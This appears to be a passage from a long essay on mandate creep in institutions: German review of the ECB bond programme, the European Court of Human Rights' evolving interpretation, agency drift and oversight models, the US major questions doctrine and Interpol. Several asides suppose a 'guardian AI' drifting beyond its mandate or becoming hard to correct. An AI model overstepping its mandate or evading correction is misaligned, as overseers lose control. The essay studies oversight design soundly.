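The EU treaties make the Court of Justice in Luxembourg responsible for interpreting them, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never fully accepted those interpretations as final. In its *Maastricht* judgment of 1993, the German court said it would itself review whether EU acts stayed within the powers the states had conferred. In *Honeywell* (2010), it narrowed this review. It would act only if an excess of power was manifest and significantly shifted the balance between the Union and the states, and only after the EU court had had a chance to rule. It let the disputed EU judgment in that case stand.

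Ten years later the German court carried out its threat. EU law gives the European Central Bank (ECB) a mandate for monetary policy and leaves economic policy mostly to the member states. From 2015 the ECB and the national central banks bought government bonds to raise inflation towards 2 per cent, about €2.1 trillion worth by November 2019. German claimants argued that this had become economic policy. The German court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018.

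In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow that ruling. Its *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) says that the EU court had looked only for "manifest" errors and had ignored the purchases' effects on savers, tenants, banks and government borrowing. The German court argued that such light review lets the ECB "gradually expand its competences on its own authority". It held that both the ECB and the EU court had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their powers. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part in the purchases within three months unless the ECB showed that it had weighed those effects against its aim.

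The complaint about light review is sound and matches what Weatherill found in the internal market cases. The remedy is less convincing, because the German judges treated a failure to give reasons as a lack of power. They found that the ECB had not explained why the benefits of buying bonds justified the drawbacks, but they did not say that it could not buy them.

Luxembourg answered within three days that it alone may declare an EU act unlawful, and the Commission's president said that it has the final word on EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. Meanwhile everyone else looked for a way out:

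- In early June 2020 the ECB adopted two decisions on whether the programme was proportionate, and concluded that it was.
- The Bundesbank passed ECB papers to the German finance ministry, which sent them on to parliament. Some were secret, and members could read them only in a special room.
- On 2 July parliament resolved by a broad majority that the ECB had done what the judgment required.
- The claimants went back to court, and in April 2021 it turned them down. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution relating to the judgment* (2021) says that government and parliament have wide discretion in how they remedy a violation.

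The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and closed them in December. According to its *December infringements package* (2021), the German government had recognised the primacy of EU law and the authority of the EU court, and had promised to use all means at its disposal to avoid another *ultra vires* finding. But a German government cannot tell its constitutional judges how to rule. The judges never withdrew their claim to review EU measures, and in December 2022 they reviewed another one, joint borrowing for the pandemic recovery fund, and let it pass.

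### Who reviews the reviewer?

Suppose the founding powers of a guardian AI appoint a panel to decide whether the AI has exceeded its mandate. The panel has limits too. Perhaps it may interpret the text of the AI's mandate but not change it. Someone will eventually accuse the panel of changing the text while claiming to interpret it. If a second panel hears that complaint, someone will have to judge the second panel's limits, and so on.

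Adding reviewers cannot end this regress. Either some body makes the final decision about its own limits, or two bodies review each other and neither can overrule the other, or the parties settle the dispute without a legal ruling, by refusing to comply or by rewriting the text.

The regress soon returns in the German judgment. It calls the member states the "Masters of the Treaties", but they can change the treaties only together, and in the meantime somebody has to decide whether the Union has exceeded its powers under them. The German court took on that job for one of the 27 states. It bases its claim partly on Article 79(3) of the German constitution, which protects certain basic principles from any amendment. If the court reads those principles too broadly, the German parliament cannot correct it by changing the constitution. The court had criticised another court that nobody could overrule,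 yet its own rulings on this point are hard for anyone in Germany to overrule.

### Is it better to leave the question open?

Perhaps, then, nobody should have the final say. Two courts that both claim it might restrain each other better than a single final judge would restrain itself, because each knows that a bad enough ruling will provoke the other. In its 2020 judgment, the German court saw a problem with giving the final say to either side. EU law would stop being uniform if every state's courts could strike down EU acts. But if no state's courts could do so, EU bodies would have sole authority over the treaties, even when their reading amounted to an amendment.

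The history since 1974 offers the idea some support. That year the German court announced, in its *Solange* ("as long as") judgment, that it would test European law against German basic rights as long as Europe had no adequate protection of its own. The European court then developed such protection, and in 1986 the German court suspended its checks. *So Long Solange* (Hilpold, 2021) describes the relationship as one of conflict and rivalry, but also of dialogue and eventually mutual respect. The *Kadi* case followed a similar course, since the Security Council improved its blacklist procedure only after a court it did not control had refused to give way. The German judges also showed restraint. They limited themselves in *Honeywell*, and in 2021 they passed up an easy opportunity to escalate.

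The results of this rivalry are modest, though. In 2020 the ECB supplied reasons and the bond purchases continued. The German threat also did little to slow the growth of EU legislation described earlier, most of which took place while the EU's court was already under that threat. The US Supreme Court, which had no rival, let Congress's power grow for almost sixty years and then set some limits on it of its own accord. Two systems this different cannot prove much, but they give no sign that rivalry greatly affects how far powers grow. Rivalry seems better at making a powerful body give reasons for its decisions.

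Rivalry also appears to restrain institutions only when each side needs the other. Germany wanted the euro to survive, and the ECB needed the Bundesbank to buy bonds, so the German judges could withhold the Bundesbank's help. The United States and the WTO panels were also rivals, but their disagreement restrained neither side because Washington could ignore the panels with few consequences. Whether any outside judge could have similar leverage over an AI is a separate question.

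National review of the EU's powers makes EU law less uniform. A 2021 post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog argues that the 2020 judgment undermined both the primacy of EU law and its equal application in every state. The article *The PSPP Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2021) says that the Commission took action against Germany to stop such rulings from spreading, above all to Hungary and Poland. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the governing party had filled with its own appointees, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. It might well have done so without the German example. But even if this right of review seems tolerable when a careful court uses it, a politically captured court can use it too.

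How much this matters depends on the rule. The Union can tolerate some disagreement about a bond programme, but if one country's court can suspend a ban on engineered plagues at home, neighbouring countries lose most of their protection too.

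## How far can the European Court of Human Rights reread its own treaty?

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg also rules on its own jurisdiction, but it depends on governments to carry out its judgments. It belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the EU. Its treaty, the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, sets out in a few short articles rights such as life, privacy and freedom from torture. People can bring a case against a state after they have tried their national courts without success.

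The Court can declare a violation and award compensation, but it cannot repeal a law. The states have promised to obey judgments against them, and the Committee of Ministers, made up of their governments, checks whether they do. Over the decades the Court has found duties in the Convention that hardly anyone saw there in 1950.

### A birching and a schoolbook

In 1972 a court on the Isle of Man sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged 15, to three strokes of the birch for assaulting another pupil. Article 3 of the Convention bans torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". The drafters probably weren't thinking of the birch, which English courts had stopped ordering only in 1948. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the Court held that the punishment was degrading, despite local support for birching. It called the Convention "a living instrument" that judges must interpret in the light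 of present-day conditions, and took account of the standards that member states by then generally accepted.

Two years earlier the Court had been much more accommodating to states. Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book with frank advice on sex for schoolchildren, and an English court fined him for obscenity. Other countries allowed the book. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the Court found no breach of free expression, because Europe had no uniform conception of morals and national authorities were better placed to judge local needs. The Court calls the room it leaves states to make such judgments the margin of appreciation.

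The living-instrument doctrine lets the Court raise the standard for every state, while the margin of appreciation lets states differ. To choose between them, the judges often look for a European consensus. If most member states have changed their laws in the same direction, the Court tends to narrow the margin for the rest. This keeps the judges from relying only on their own opinions, but it also means a state's duties can grow because other states passed new laws.

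### From Rees to Goodwin

Mark Rees, a British trans man, wanted his birth certificate to record him as male. In 1986 the Court ruled by twelve votes to three that Britain's refusal did not breach Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. It found little common ground among the member states, so it gave Britain wide discretion, but it told Britain to keep the matter under review. Similar claims failed in 1990 by ten votes to eight, and in 1998 by eleven to nine.

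By 1998 the campaign group Liberty had surveyed 37 countries and found that only four, including Britain, did not let transgender people change the sex on their birth certificates. The majority of the court's judges replied that countries still disagreed about the consequences for marriage, parenthood and other matters. Four years later, in *Goodwin v. United Kingdom*, all seventeen judges ruled against Britain, and Parliament changed the law in 2004.

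The spread of new national laws explains why the votes became so close, but not why the result changed in 2002. Liberty's updated survey had found no further increase in the number of European countries giving full recognition. The Court now gave less weight to the lack of a common European approach than to a continuing international trend, which included countries such as Australia and New Zealand. It had also lost patience with Britain, which had done nothing after being told repeatedly to review its law. The consensus method therefore restrains judges only loosely, because they can choose whether to count countries or look for a trend, and whether to compare the basic rule or its details. A guardian AI told to follow world opinion on what counts as a weapon would have the same choices.

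### A duty to cut emissions

The consensus method was under more strain in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women argued that their government was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. Sixteen of the seventeen judges found a breach of Article 8, which does not mention the environment.

The majority started from earlier cases in which the Court had applied Article 8 to pollution that seriously affected people's health or quality of life. It then cited the living-instrument doctrine, the scientific evidence and a growing international consensus that climate change threatens human rights. It based its finding of consensus partly on treaties the states had joined, such as the Paris Agreement, rather than on a count of national laws recognising a right to climate protection.

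The majority then gave states a narrow margin of appreciation over whether to fight climate change and what overall targets to set, but a wide one over the means. Each state must adopt binding rules aimed at net-zero emissions within roughly three decades, with interim targets and a carbon budget or equivalent limit on its total emissions. Switzerland had not set such a limit and had missed earlier targets.

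The Swiss government pointed out that one country can do little about a global problem. The Court answered that each state is responsible for its own share, so a small contribution to a large total was no defence, as in *Wickard v. Filburn*.

The judges limited who could sue. They rejected the claims of four individual women, who had not shown that they were affected severely enough, and allowed only the association to proceed. The majority opened a new route for associations but wanted to keep the Convention's rule that people can't sue on behalf of the general public.

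Most of the eight intervening governments agreed with Switzerland that the Court should not use the Convention to enforce climate policy. The Court replied that it could enforce only the Convention, but that other treaties must influence how it read the Convention. There is a real but rather small difference between enforcing a treaty and using it to interpret the Convention. The states had agreed to the Paris Agreement's aims on the understanding that each would decide its own contribution, and now a court would review whether their plans were adequate.

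Judge Tim Eicke dissented on Article 8, though he shared the majority's alarm about the climate. He thought his colleagues had gone well beyond "the permissible limits of evolutive interpretation". In 1999, 2003 and 2009, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had proposed adding environmental rights to the Convention, but governments had not agreed. Under its case law, the Court cannot derive a right from the Convention that was not there at the outset, particularly if the states left it out deliberately.

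Eicke also doubted that the Court could do the work, noting that a UN team had needed 21 experts to review an earlier Swiss emissions report. He warned against treating Swiss voters' rejection of a stricter climate law in 2021 as a reason to find a violation. That point is weaker than it looks, because in 2023 the voters approved a law committing Switzerland to net zero by 2050.

His argument about the missing protocol is much stronger. An expert committee of the Council of Europe was still considering a new instrument on the environment when the Court ruled, much as the child labour amendment was still pending when the US Supreme Court decided *Darby*. The majority could answer that it was protecting people from harm, as the Court had in the pollution cases. But a duty to set a national carbon budget goes far beyond a duty to control a dangerous factory, and by the test of order set out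 earlier, the ruling looks like mandate creep.

### What the states agreed to

The best case for evolving interpretation is that rights limited to their 1950 meaning would protect very little. Several of the founding states punished sex between men, and the Convention itself allowed the death penalty. Its drafters chose broad terms such as "degrading" and "private life" rather than a list of forbidden practices, and the preamble refers to the "further realisation" of human rights. Adding rights by optional protocol is a poor substitute because it binds only the states that ratify it, which are often the ones that need it least.

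Critics of this kind of rereading argue that states consented to particular duties and kept the power to add others. When judges read a new duty into the Convention, it binds even a government that would have refused to sign up to it, and that country's parliament cannot overrule the judges. The country can leave the Convention, but its people then lose all the Convention's other protections too.

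The argument from consent is weaker than it was in 1978, because 26 of the present 46 members joined the Council of Europe after *Tyrer*, knowing how the Court read its treaty. But accepting a method doesn't mean accepting every result. The defence of evolving interpretation is much stronger for cases like *Tyrer* than for cases like the Swiss one, because they involve different kinds of duty. In *Tyrer* the duty not to degrade people stayed the same, while opinions about what was degrading had changed. In the Swiss case the Court required a state to build a system of regulation that the treaty's text barely suggests.

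### The governments answer

In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament accused the Court of judicial activism and declared that Switzerland had no reason to do more. The government also said its policy was already adequate. In March 2025 the Committee of Ministers kept the case open and asked for more information. Switzerland has promised to cut emissions by at least 65 per cent from 1990 levels by 2035, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. The promise is poor evidence that the judgment worked, because new targets were due under the Paris Agreement anyway.

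Governments had begun pushing back long before this. In 2005 the Court ruled against Britain's ban on prisoners voting, and in 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. By then the member states were holding conferences on reforming the Court, a series that *Legal Change in Times of Backlash* traces back to 2010. At the 2012 conference in Brighton, they agreed to write the margin of appreciation into the Convention's preamble.

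Protocol 15 made that change in 2021, after every member state had ratified it. Under the amended preamble, states have the primary responsibility for protecting rights and enjoy a margin of appreciation, subject to the Court's supervision. The states, as principals, had formally amended the mandate of their agent, the Court, but left it to decide how wide the margin should be. In the Swiss case, the judges cited the new preamble and then narrowed the margin on climate targets.

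Migration caused the next dispute. In May 2025 nine governments, led by Denmark and Italy, published an open letter about the Court's case law. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court* quotes their complaint of "too many limits" on their ability to decide whom to expel. In December, 27 states signed a similar statement. On 15 May 2026 all 46 Council of Europe members adopted the Chişinău Declaration.

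The declaration, which EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation* reprints, is not legally binding. It reaffirms that the ban on torture is absolute and that states must obey judgments against them. But it says the threshold for inhuman treatment should stay "high and constant", so as not to obstruct expulsions unnecessarily. It also invokes the living-instrument doctrine when discussing hostile states that send migrants across a border to pressure a neighbour.

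Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, calls this "reversed dynamism" because governments are using a doctrine that had mostly expanded migrants' rights to argue for limiting those rights. In the Swiss case, the Court had linked the doctrine to an "increasingly high standard" of protection, but present-day conditions can also be a reason to lower a standard. A guardian AI that read its mandate this way could drop protections that communities had relied on, as well as add new duties.

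### Did the pressure work?

Stiansen and Voeten (2020), in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, compared the Court's treatment of different states before and after the reform conferences. They found that it ruled less often against established democracies that had criticised it at the conferences. They attribute this to the Court's need for such states' support to remain effective.

Helfer and Voeten (2022), in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?*, found that more dissenting opinions than before accused the Court of quietly cutting back rights it had previously recognised. This is weaker evidence, since dissenting judges may exaggerate what the majority has done. Other scholars reject the conclusion and point out that the conferences also produced strong collective support for the Court.

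The pressure may affect the Court most on the issues governments care about most. In *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash*, Yildiz and Yüksel (2025) argue that a court can give way on politically sensitive issues while ruling as usual on others. This would explain how the Court could become more cautious about migration and still create a climate duty in 2024.

The rules on collective expulsion fit this pattern. *How strict is the European Court of Human Rights in migration cases?* (Desmet, Sevrin and Spijkerboer, 2026) traces how the Court relaxed them. In 2002 the Court required states to assess each person's case before expelling a group. In 2016 it required only that people have a chance to object. In 2020 it let Spain return, without any individual assessment, people who had climbed a border fence, because they could have applied to enter legally.

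That last ruling came five years before the nine governments' letter, so the letter cannot have started the trend. The earlier conferences may have contributed, but so may the arrival of more than a million migrants in Europe in 2015. Governments also nominate the judges, so they can change the case law through appointments, without intimidating anyone.

Desmet and colleagues think the governments' objections are exaggerated. Over the past ten years, fewer than 2 per cent of complaints to the Court concerned migration, and it found a violation in only 6 per cent of those. Belgian judges suspended 39 return decisions in 2025, when the country carried out 2,650 forced removals. Thym replies that new violations are only part of the Court's effect, because national courts apply its older, more generous judgments every day. The Belgian figures partly address this point, but only for one country.

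In February 2026 the Court let Sweden refuse a residence permit to an Azerbaijani man whose wife was dying there, because he had confessed to torture and kidnapping in his home country. Schultz and Vedsted-Hansen (2026), in *V.N. and Others v. Sweden*, criticise the majority for relying on a wide margin of appreciation without asking whether the man was still dangerous. The judgment came after the governments' two statements but before the declaration, and it continued an existing trend.

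Thym had suggested that the Court's ruling on border guards who sent migrants back to Belarus would be a first test of the declaration. Neighbouring states had accused Belarus of using the migrants as a weapon. On 24 November 2026 the Court found that Poland and Latvia had violated migrants' rights (Euronews, *Poland, Latvia violated human rights by removing migrants to Belarus*, 2026). But it also held that returning people to Belarus does not in itself breach the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, according to Ziegler (2026), in *ECtHR rules against Poland and Latvia over migrant pushbacks at Belarus border*.

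Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026) calls the judgments a "devastating blow" to that ban. It says summary returns now breach the ban only if people have "evident personal vulnerabilities" or can show a real and immediate danger. The two governments lost their cases, but the Court gave them and their neighbours much of the legal leeway they had asked for in Chişinău.

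## Can a legislature keep an agency within its statute?

Agencies move away from what legislators intended when delegating the work, which political scientists call agency drift. This happens even though a national legislature seems to have much more power over its agencies than the governments behind the Strasbourg court had over the court. Those governments could amend the court's treaty only if all of them ratified the change. A legislature creates agencies by ordinary law, votes on their budgets and can summon their heads to explain themselves.

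Agencies can drift partly because their staff know more than legislators about power stations or vaccines, which is usually why the legislators delegated the work. They can also drift because overturning an agency's decision takes a new law that several parties have to agree on. The need for agreement is less obvious than the gap in knowledge but may matter more, since it protects an agency even when everyone can see what it is doing.

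### A scale from 0 to 100

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast analysed the problem with a spatial model in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). Policies are points in a space, and each party prefers points closer to its own ideal. Their diagrams have two dimensions, but one is enough to show the main result.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly a government limits air pollution. Three parties must agree to any new law, as the House, the Senate and the president normally must in the United States. Their ideal points are 20, 40 and 60. There is no law yet, so policy stands at 0, and they agree on a statute that sets it at 30. All three prefer 30 to 0. The agency that carries out the statute would prefer 70, and it can reason as follows:

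1. If it enforces the law at 60, the party at 60 has exactly what it wants and will block any correction.
2. Every other point from 20 to 60 is also safe, because any move away from it would take policy further from at least one party's ideal. This range is the gridlock interval.
3. If the agency goes all the way to 70, all three parties want a lower number. The party at 60 will accept anything between 50 and 70, so they will probably settle somewhere from 50 to 60.
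4. The agency therefore does best by stopping at 60, which is 30 points above the statute.

The party at 20 now regrets agreeing to the law, because policy is 40 points from its ideal, up from 20 when there was no law. Even if the agency overreaches and the parties correct it, they won't return policy to 30, because the party at 60 has no reason to accept a policy that low again.

The agency can drift further when correction is harder. If a fourth party, with an ideal point of 80, must also agree to any correction, the safe range stretches from 20 to 80 and the agency can set policy at 70, the point it prefers.

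| Who must agree to a correction | Policies safe from reversal | Where the agency can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Parties at 20, 40 and 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 |
| The same three and one at 50 | 20 to 60 | 60 |
| The same three and one at 80 | 20 to 80 | 70 |
| Any two of the original three | Only 40 | 40 |

The last row shows the drawback of making correction easy. A simple majority can rein in the agency, but it can also abandon the original bargain, so policy ends up at 40 instead of 30. A rule that only a consensus of major powers may amend a guardian AI's mandate would be the other extreme, making correction very hard.

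The model shows how far an agency could stray from its statute without being stopped, which may be farther than it will try to go. McCubbins and colleagues note that the model assumes a single round, whereas legislators can punish an agency in next year's budget. A president can also dismiss many agency heads without Congress's approval.

### Evidence for the model

McCubbins and colleagues' main example is of drift by judges. Congress passed strong amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1970. Federal courts then read the act as requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already clean, which most legislators had apparently not expected. Congress could not substantially undo this because some of the people whose consent it needed liked the result. Instead, to protect itself from further surprises, Congress made the EPA follow more elaborate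 procedures in 1977.

Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (2001), found a similar pattern in Europe. The Court of Justice was at its boldest until 1987, when any government could in practice block EU legislation. Majority voting then made it easier to correct the Court's interpretations of ordinary EU laws, and observers noticed that its influence seemed to decline. Its interpretations of the treaties remained just as hard to reverse, which may be why it could decide *Bosman* as it did in 1995. The timing fits the model, but a single change in voting rules is weak evidence.

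Foster (2021), in *Three Essays on Executive Action*, challenges the use of gridlock intervals to explain why Congress fails to legislate. Members who expect the president to act alone have a reason to strike a deal first. Foster argues that they may give up authority willingly so that voters and interest groups attack the president instead of them. On this view, some apparent drift occurs because the principal, Congress, is avoiding blame.

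### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways legislators can watch an agency. In police-patrol oversight, legislators or their staff routinely inspect a sample of the agency's work through audits, hearings and reports. In fire-alarm oversight, they give the people affected by the agency ways to find out what it is doing and to complain, and they step in when someone complains. Scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress sensibly preferred alarms, which take less of legislators' time and direct them to problems that voters care about.

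Oversight that relies on complaints has gaps. People can't complain about decisions they never hear of, and legislators have to tell real grievances from lobbying. If an agency expands in a direction that suits all the groups watching it, nobody complains. A guardian AI that gradually took on disaster relief might draw no complaints for this reason.

Hall and Miler (2008) point out that the alarm scheme also relies on individual legislators choosing to intervene, and that researchers knew far less about those choices than about the formal rules. If the agency has stayed inside the gridlock interval, a legislator who intervenes still cannot get a new law passed.

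The evidence on whether oversight works is mixed. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein) finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although Congress is poorly designed for the job. Clinton and colleagues (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus about who influenced their work. According to Poliscidata's *Congress Oversight vs White House Influence on Agencies*, the survey showed that spreading oversight over more committees weakened Congress as a whole, though it may have helped individual members win votes.

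### Stacking the deck

Since correcting an agency afterwards is so hard, legislators may do better to constrain it in advance. They often don't know enough to write down exactly what it must do, so McCubbins, Noll and Weingast proposed in 1987 that legislators use procedure instead. Legislators may not know which decisions the agency will face, but they know whose interests the law was supposed to serve, and they can give those groups an advantage in the agency's later proceedings, a technique called deck-stacking.

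A legislature can influence an agency's decisions by choosing who bears the burden of proof. A drug company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, while under the chemicals law of the time the government had to show that a chemical was dangerous before banning it. Given equally uncertain evidence, an agency will therefore restrict more drugs than chemicals. Legislators can also decide who may take part in a hearing or challenge a decision in court, and whether the agency has money to do its own research or must rely on what industry tells it.

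Procedures also slow an agency down. Under formal rulemaking, an American agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, and publish its evidence. Critics have long complained about the delay, but McCubbins and colleagues think legislators want it because it gives them time to act before the agency changes the status quo. In the numerical example, the party at 20 needs to hear about the agency's plan while policy is still at 30. Congress can then use a clause in a large spending bill to forbid the agency to spend money on the plan.

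*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla, 1998) provides evidence against the deck-stacking theory. It examines a change in how Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, paid doctors. The theory predicts that the agency would respond most to the doctors whom Congress meant the reform to benefit. Instead, it was more responsive to those who expected to lose money, who probably wrote better comments. Balla concludes that inviting comments did not work as the theory predicts, but not that Congress lacked influence.

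Deck-stacking is also a weak defence against mandate creep because it protects favoured groups rather than the wording of a mandate. McCubbins and colleagues accept that an agency's policy will change when those groups change their minds, and regard this as an advantage. If the groups come to want a larger agency, the procedures will help them get one.

### When the legislature changes

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described another problem in a 1989 commentary. The legislators who passed a law may lose the next election. *A Race for the Regs* explains that the new majority can repeal the law but may find it easier to use hearings and budgets to make the agency apply it differently. This is coalitional drift, as opposed to bureaucratic drift, which comes from the agency's own preferences.

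Protecting a law from one kind of drift tends to expose it to the other. An agency with a secure budget and a head whom nobody can dismiss will resist a new majority, but it is also free to follow its own views. A closely supervised agency has little room for its own views and will do whatever its current supervisors want. It may look obedient while its work outgrows the statute without any formal decision to change the law. A guardian AI with no ambitions of its own could drift in the same way if it took informal guidance from whoever currently governed the founding powers.

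Courts can in principle guard against both kinds, because they can hold an agency to the words of a statute no matter who is in office. Since 2021 the US Supreme Court has done this more aggressively.

### A health agency bans evictions

In 2020 Congress responded to Covid-19 by banning evictions for 120 days from homes with certain kinds of federal support. After the ban lapsed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, imposed its own. It relied on a 1944 law that allows rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of infectious disease. The CDC reasoned that evicted tenants would move into shared housing and infect each other.

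Congress extended the agency's ban by a month that December, and the CDC then kept renewing it. In June 2021 the Supreme Court let the ban stand by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the five, wrote in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) that the agency had exceeded its authority, but he thought an orderly end was better because the ban had only a few weeks left to run. Congress did not renew the ban. In August the CDC issued a slightly narrower version, which still applied to about 80 per cent of the country and up to 17 million tenants at risk, according to Quimbee's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The Court ended that version on 26 August, by six votes to three.

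The majority relied on the rest of the 1944 law. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Alabama Assn. of Realtors* notes that the law also identifies the kinds of measures the agency might take, including fumigation and pest extermination. These act on the disease much more directly than a rule about rent. The dissenters answered that the law's wording was broad and allowed even greater restrictions than this one.

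The CDC's eviction ban is a fairly clear case of mandate creep, even though Congress extended it by one month. Congress had set a time limit on its own ban, and the CDC continued the policy without a new decision from Congress. When Congress passed its ban, nobody had thought the 1944 law gave the CDC control over tenancies. The case also shows how slowly a court can act, since five justices thought in June that the CDC's ban was unlawful, but it lasted until late August.

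### Power stations and major questions

The Court named its approach the "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set limits for power stations based on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that the best system was for electricity companies to shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court suspended the plan in 2016, and it never took effect. In 2022 six justices ruled that the Act's phrase did not let the agency push the whole country away from coal.

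Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment, the lawyer Max Sarinsky reads the Supreme Court's cases as applying the doctrine only when a claimed power is new, would transform the agency's role and has great economic and political significance. The Court used similar reasoning against a workplace vaccine rule covering 84 million people and a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt.

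Vague wording usually helps an institution expand its powers, as it did for Congress and the Security Council. The doctrine reverses this effect. The greater the change a claimed power would bring, the less an agency can rely on a vague phrase to justify it.

### The end of Chevron deference

For forty years, American courts had deferred to agencies on unclear statutes. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have chosen another. In 2013 the Supreme Court confirmed that this deference covered an agency's reading of the limits of its own authority. Agencies therefore had a limited form of *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide the extent of one's own jurisdiction.

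*Loper Bright* (2024) ended this deference. Herring fishermen challenged a federal rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but did not specify who paid for them in this fishery. The lower courts ruled for the agency, but the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's views. It sent the payment dispute back to the lower courts. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, but judges now decide the limits of that discretion.

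### Tariffs in an emergency

In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods after declaring an emergency. The tariffs were 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 per cent on goods from every trading partner. At one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent.

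The Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The act lists what a president may do in nine verbs, including "block" and "prohibit", but doesn't mention taxes or duties. No earlier president had used it for tariffs in almost half a century. When Congress does delegate power over tariffs, it says so and usually sets limits. One law, for example, caps them at 15 per cent for 150 days.

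Congress had written IEEPA partly to deal with earlier drift. A House committee reported in 1977 that presidents had turned a 1917 wartime law into "something quite different from what was envisioned". At first Congress could also end a declared emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in another case, so Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. In the model, this makes the agent, here the president, one of the parties who must agree to a correction. The agent can then keep its favourite policy by blocking any change, unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override the veto.

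The ruling left the president some power to impose tariffs, just as the insurance mandate had survived the limit on the commerce power. Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought other statutes would allow most or all of the same tariffs. The Court replied that those statutes have their own procedures and limits.

### What judges gain

Critics object that such doctrines move power from agencies to judges instead of returning it to Congress. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her *West Virginia* dissent, quoted in HULR's *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the Court "appoints itself" the decision-maker on climate policy. Judges must decide which questions are major, and "major" is as open to interpretation as "commerce". Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested that billions of dollars in private costs could make a question major, which Sarinsky considers a low bar in an economy of over $30 trillion.

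The tariff votes support this objection. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan and two others said ordinary interpretation was enough. The three dissenters accept the doctrine but thought the tariffs satisfied it, and would not have applied it to foreign affairs anyway. Sarinsky notes the irony that several justices who favour a strong doctrine voted to uphold the tariffs, while sceptics voted against them. Gorsuch complained that Kagan's group had read equally broad laws generously when they gave power to health and environmental agencies. The complaint has some force, but it applies equally to the dissenters, who had read those laws narrowly.

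The major questions doctrine can also stop an agency from doing what Congress told it to do. Kagan argued that legislators often write broad laws on purpose because they know they can't foresee new problems or judge technical solutions. The Clean Air Act required the best system for reducing emissions, which the EPA said was shifting away from coal. If judges demand that Congress name a method in advance, an agency may be unable to use the most effective one just because its effects are large.

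Gorsuch replied in the tariff case that the doctrine is "pro-Congress", and compared it to old rules about private agents. In an 1841 English case, a mine manager could not borrow money on the owners' credit without express authority, even in an emergency. Gorsuch added that a private principal can dismiss an agent who goes too far, but Congress may find it "almost impossible" to take back a power once judges have read it into a statute, because presidents will veto the attempt.

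That is a good argument for caution about presidential power, but judges' mistakes can be just as hard to reverse. If a court narrows the example statute from 30 to 20, the party at 20 will block any correction. How much this matters depends on who wants the power back. A president who loses the power to set tariffs would sign a law restoring it, so only Congress needs persuading. The EPA would also need a new law to regain a lost power, and senators from coal states could vote against it.

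## How do governments misuse Interpol's neutral police network?

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, links the police forces of 196 countries and passes requests between them. It cannot arrest anyone, and its constitution forbids it to take part in politics. Governments have still used it to pursue journalists, businessmen and dissidents who have fled abroad.

Congress, the Security Council and the American agencies all claimed wider powers, but Interpol mostly hasn't. Instead, some of its members misuse it by sending it cases that its mandate excludes and presenting them as ordinary crime.

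### The ban on politics

Under Article 2 of its constitution, Interpol must promote "the widest possible mutual assistance" between criminal police forces, in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It deals with "ordinary law crimes" such as murder and fraud. Article 3 strictly forbids any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character.

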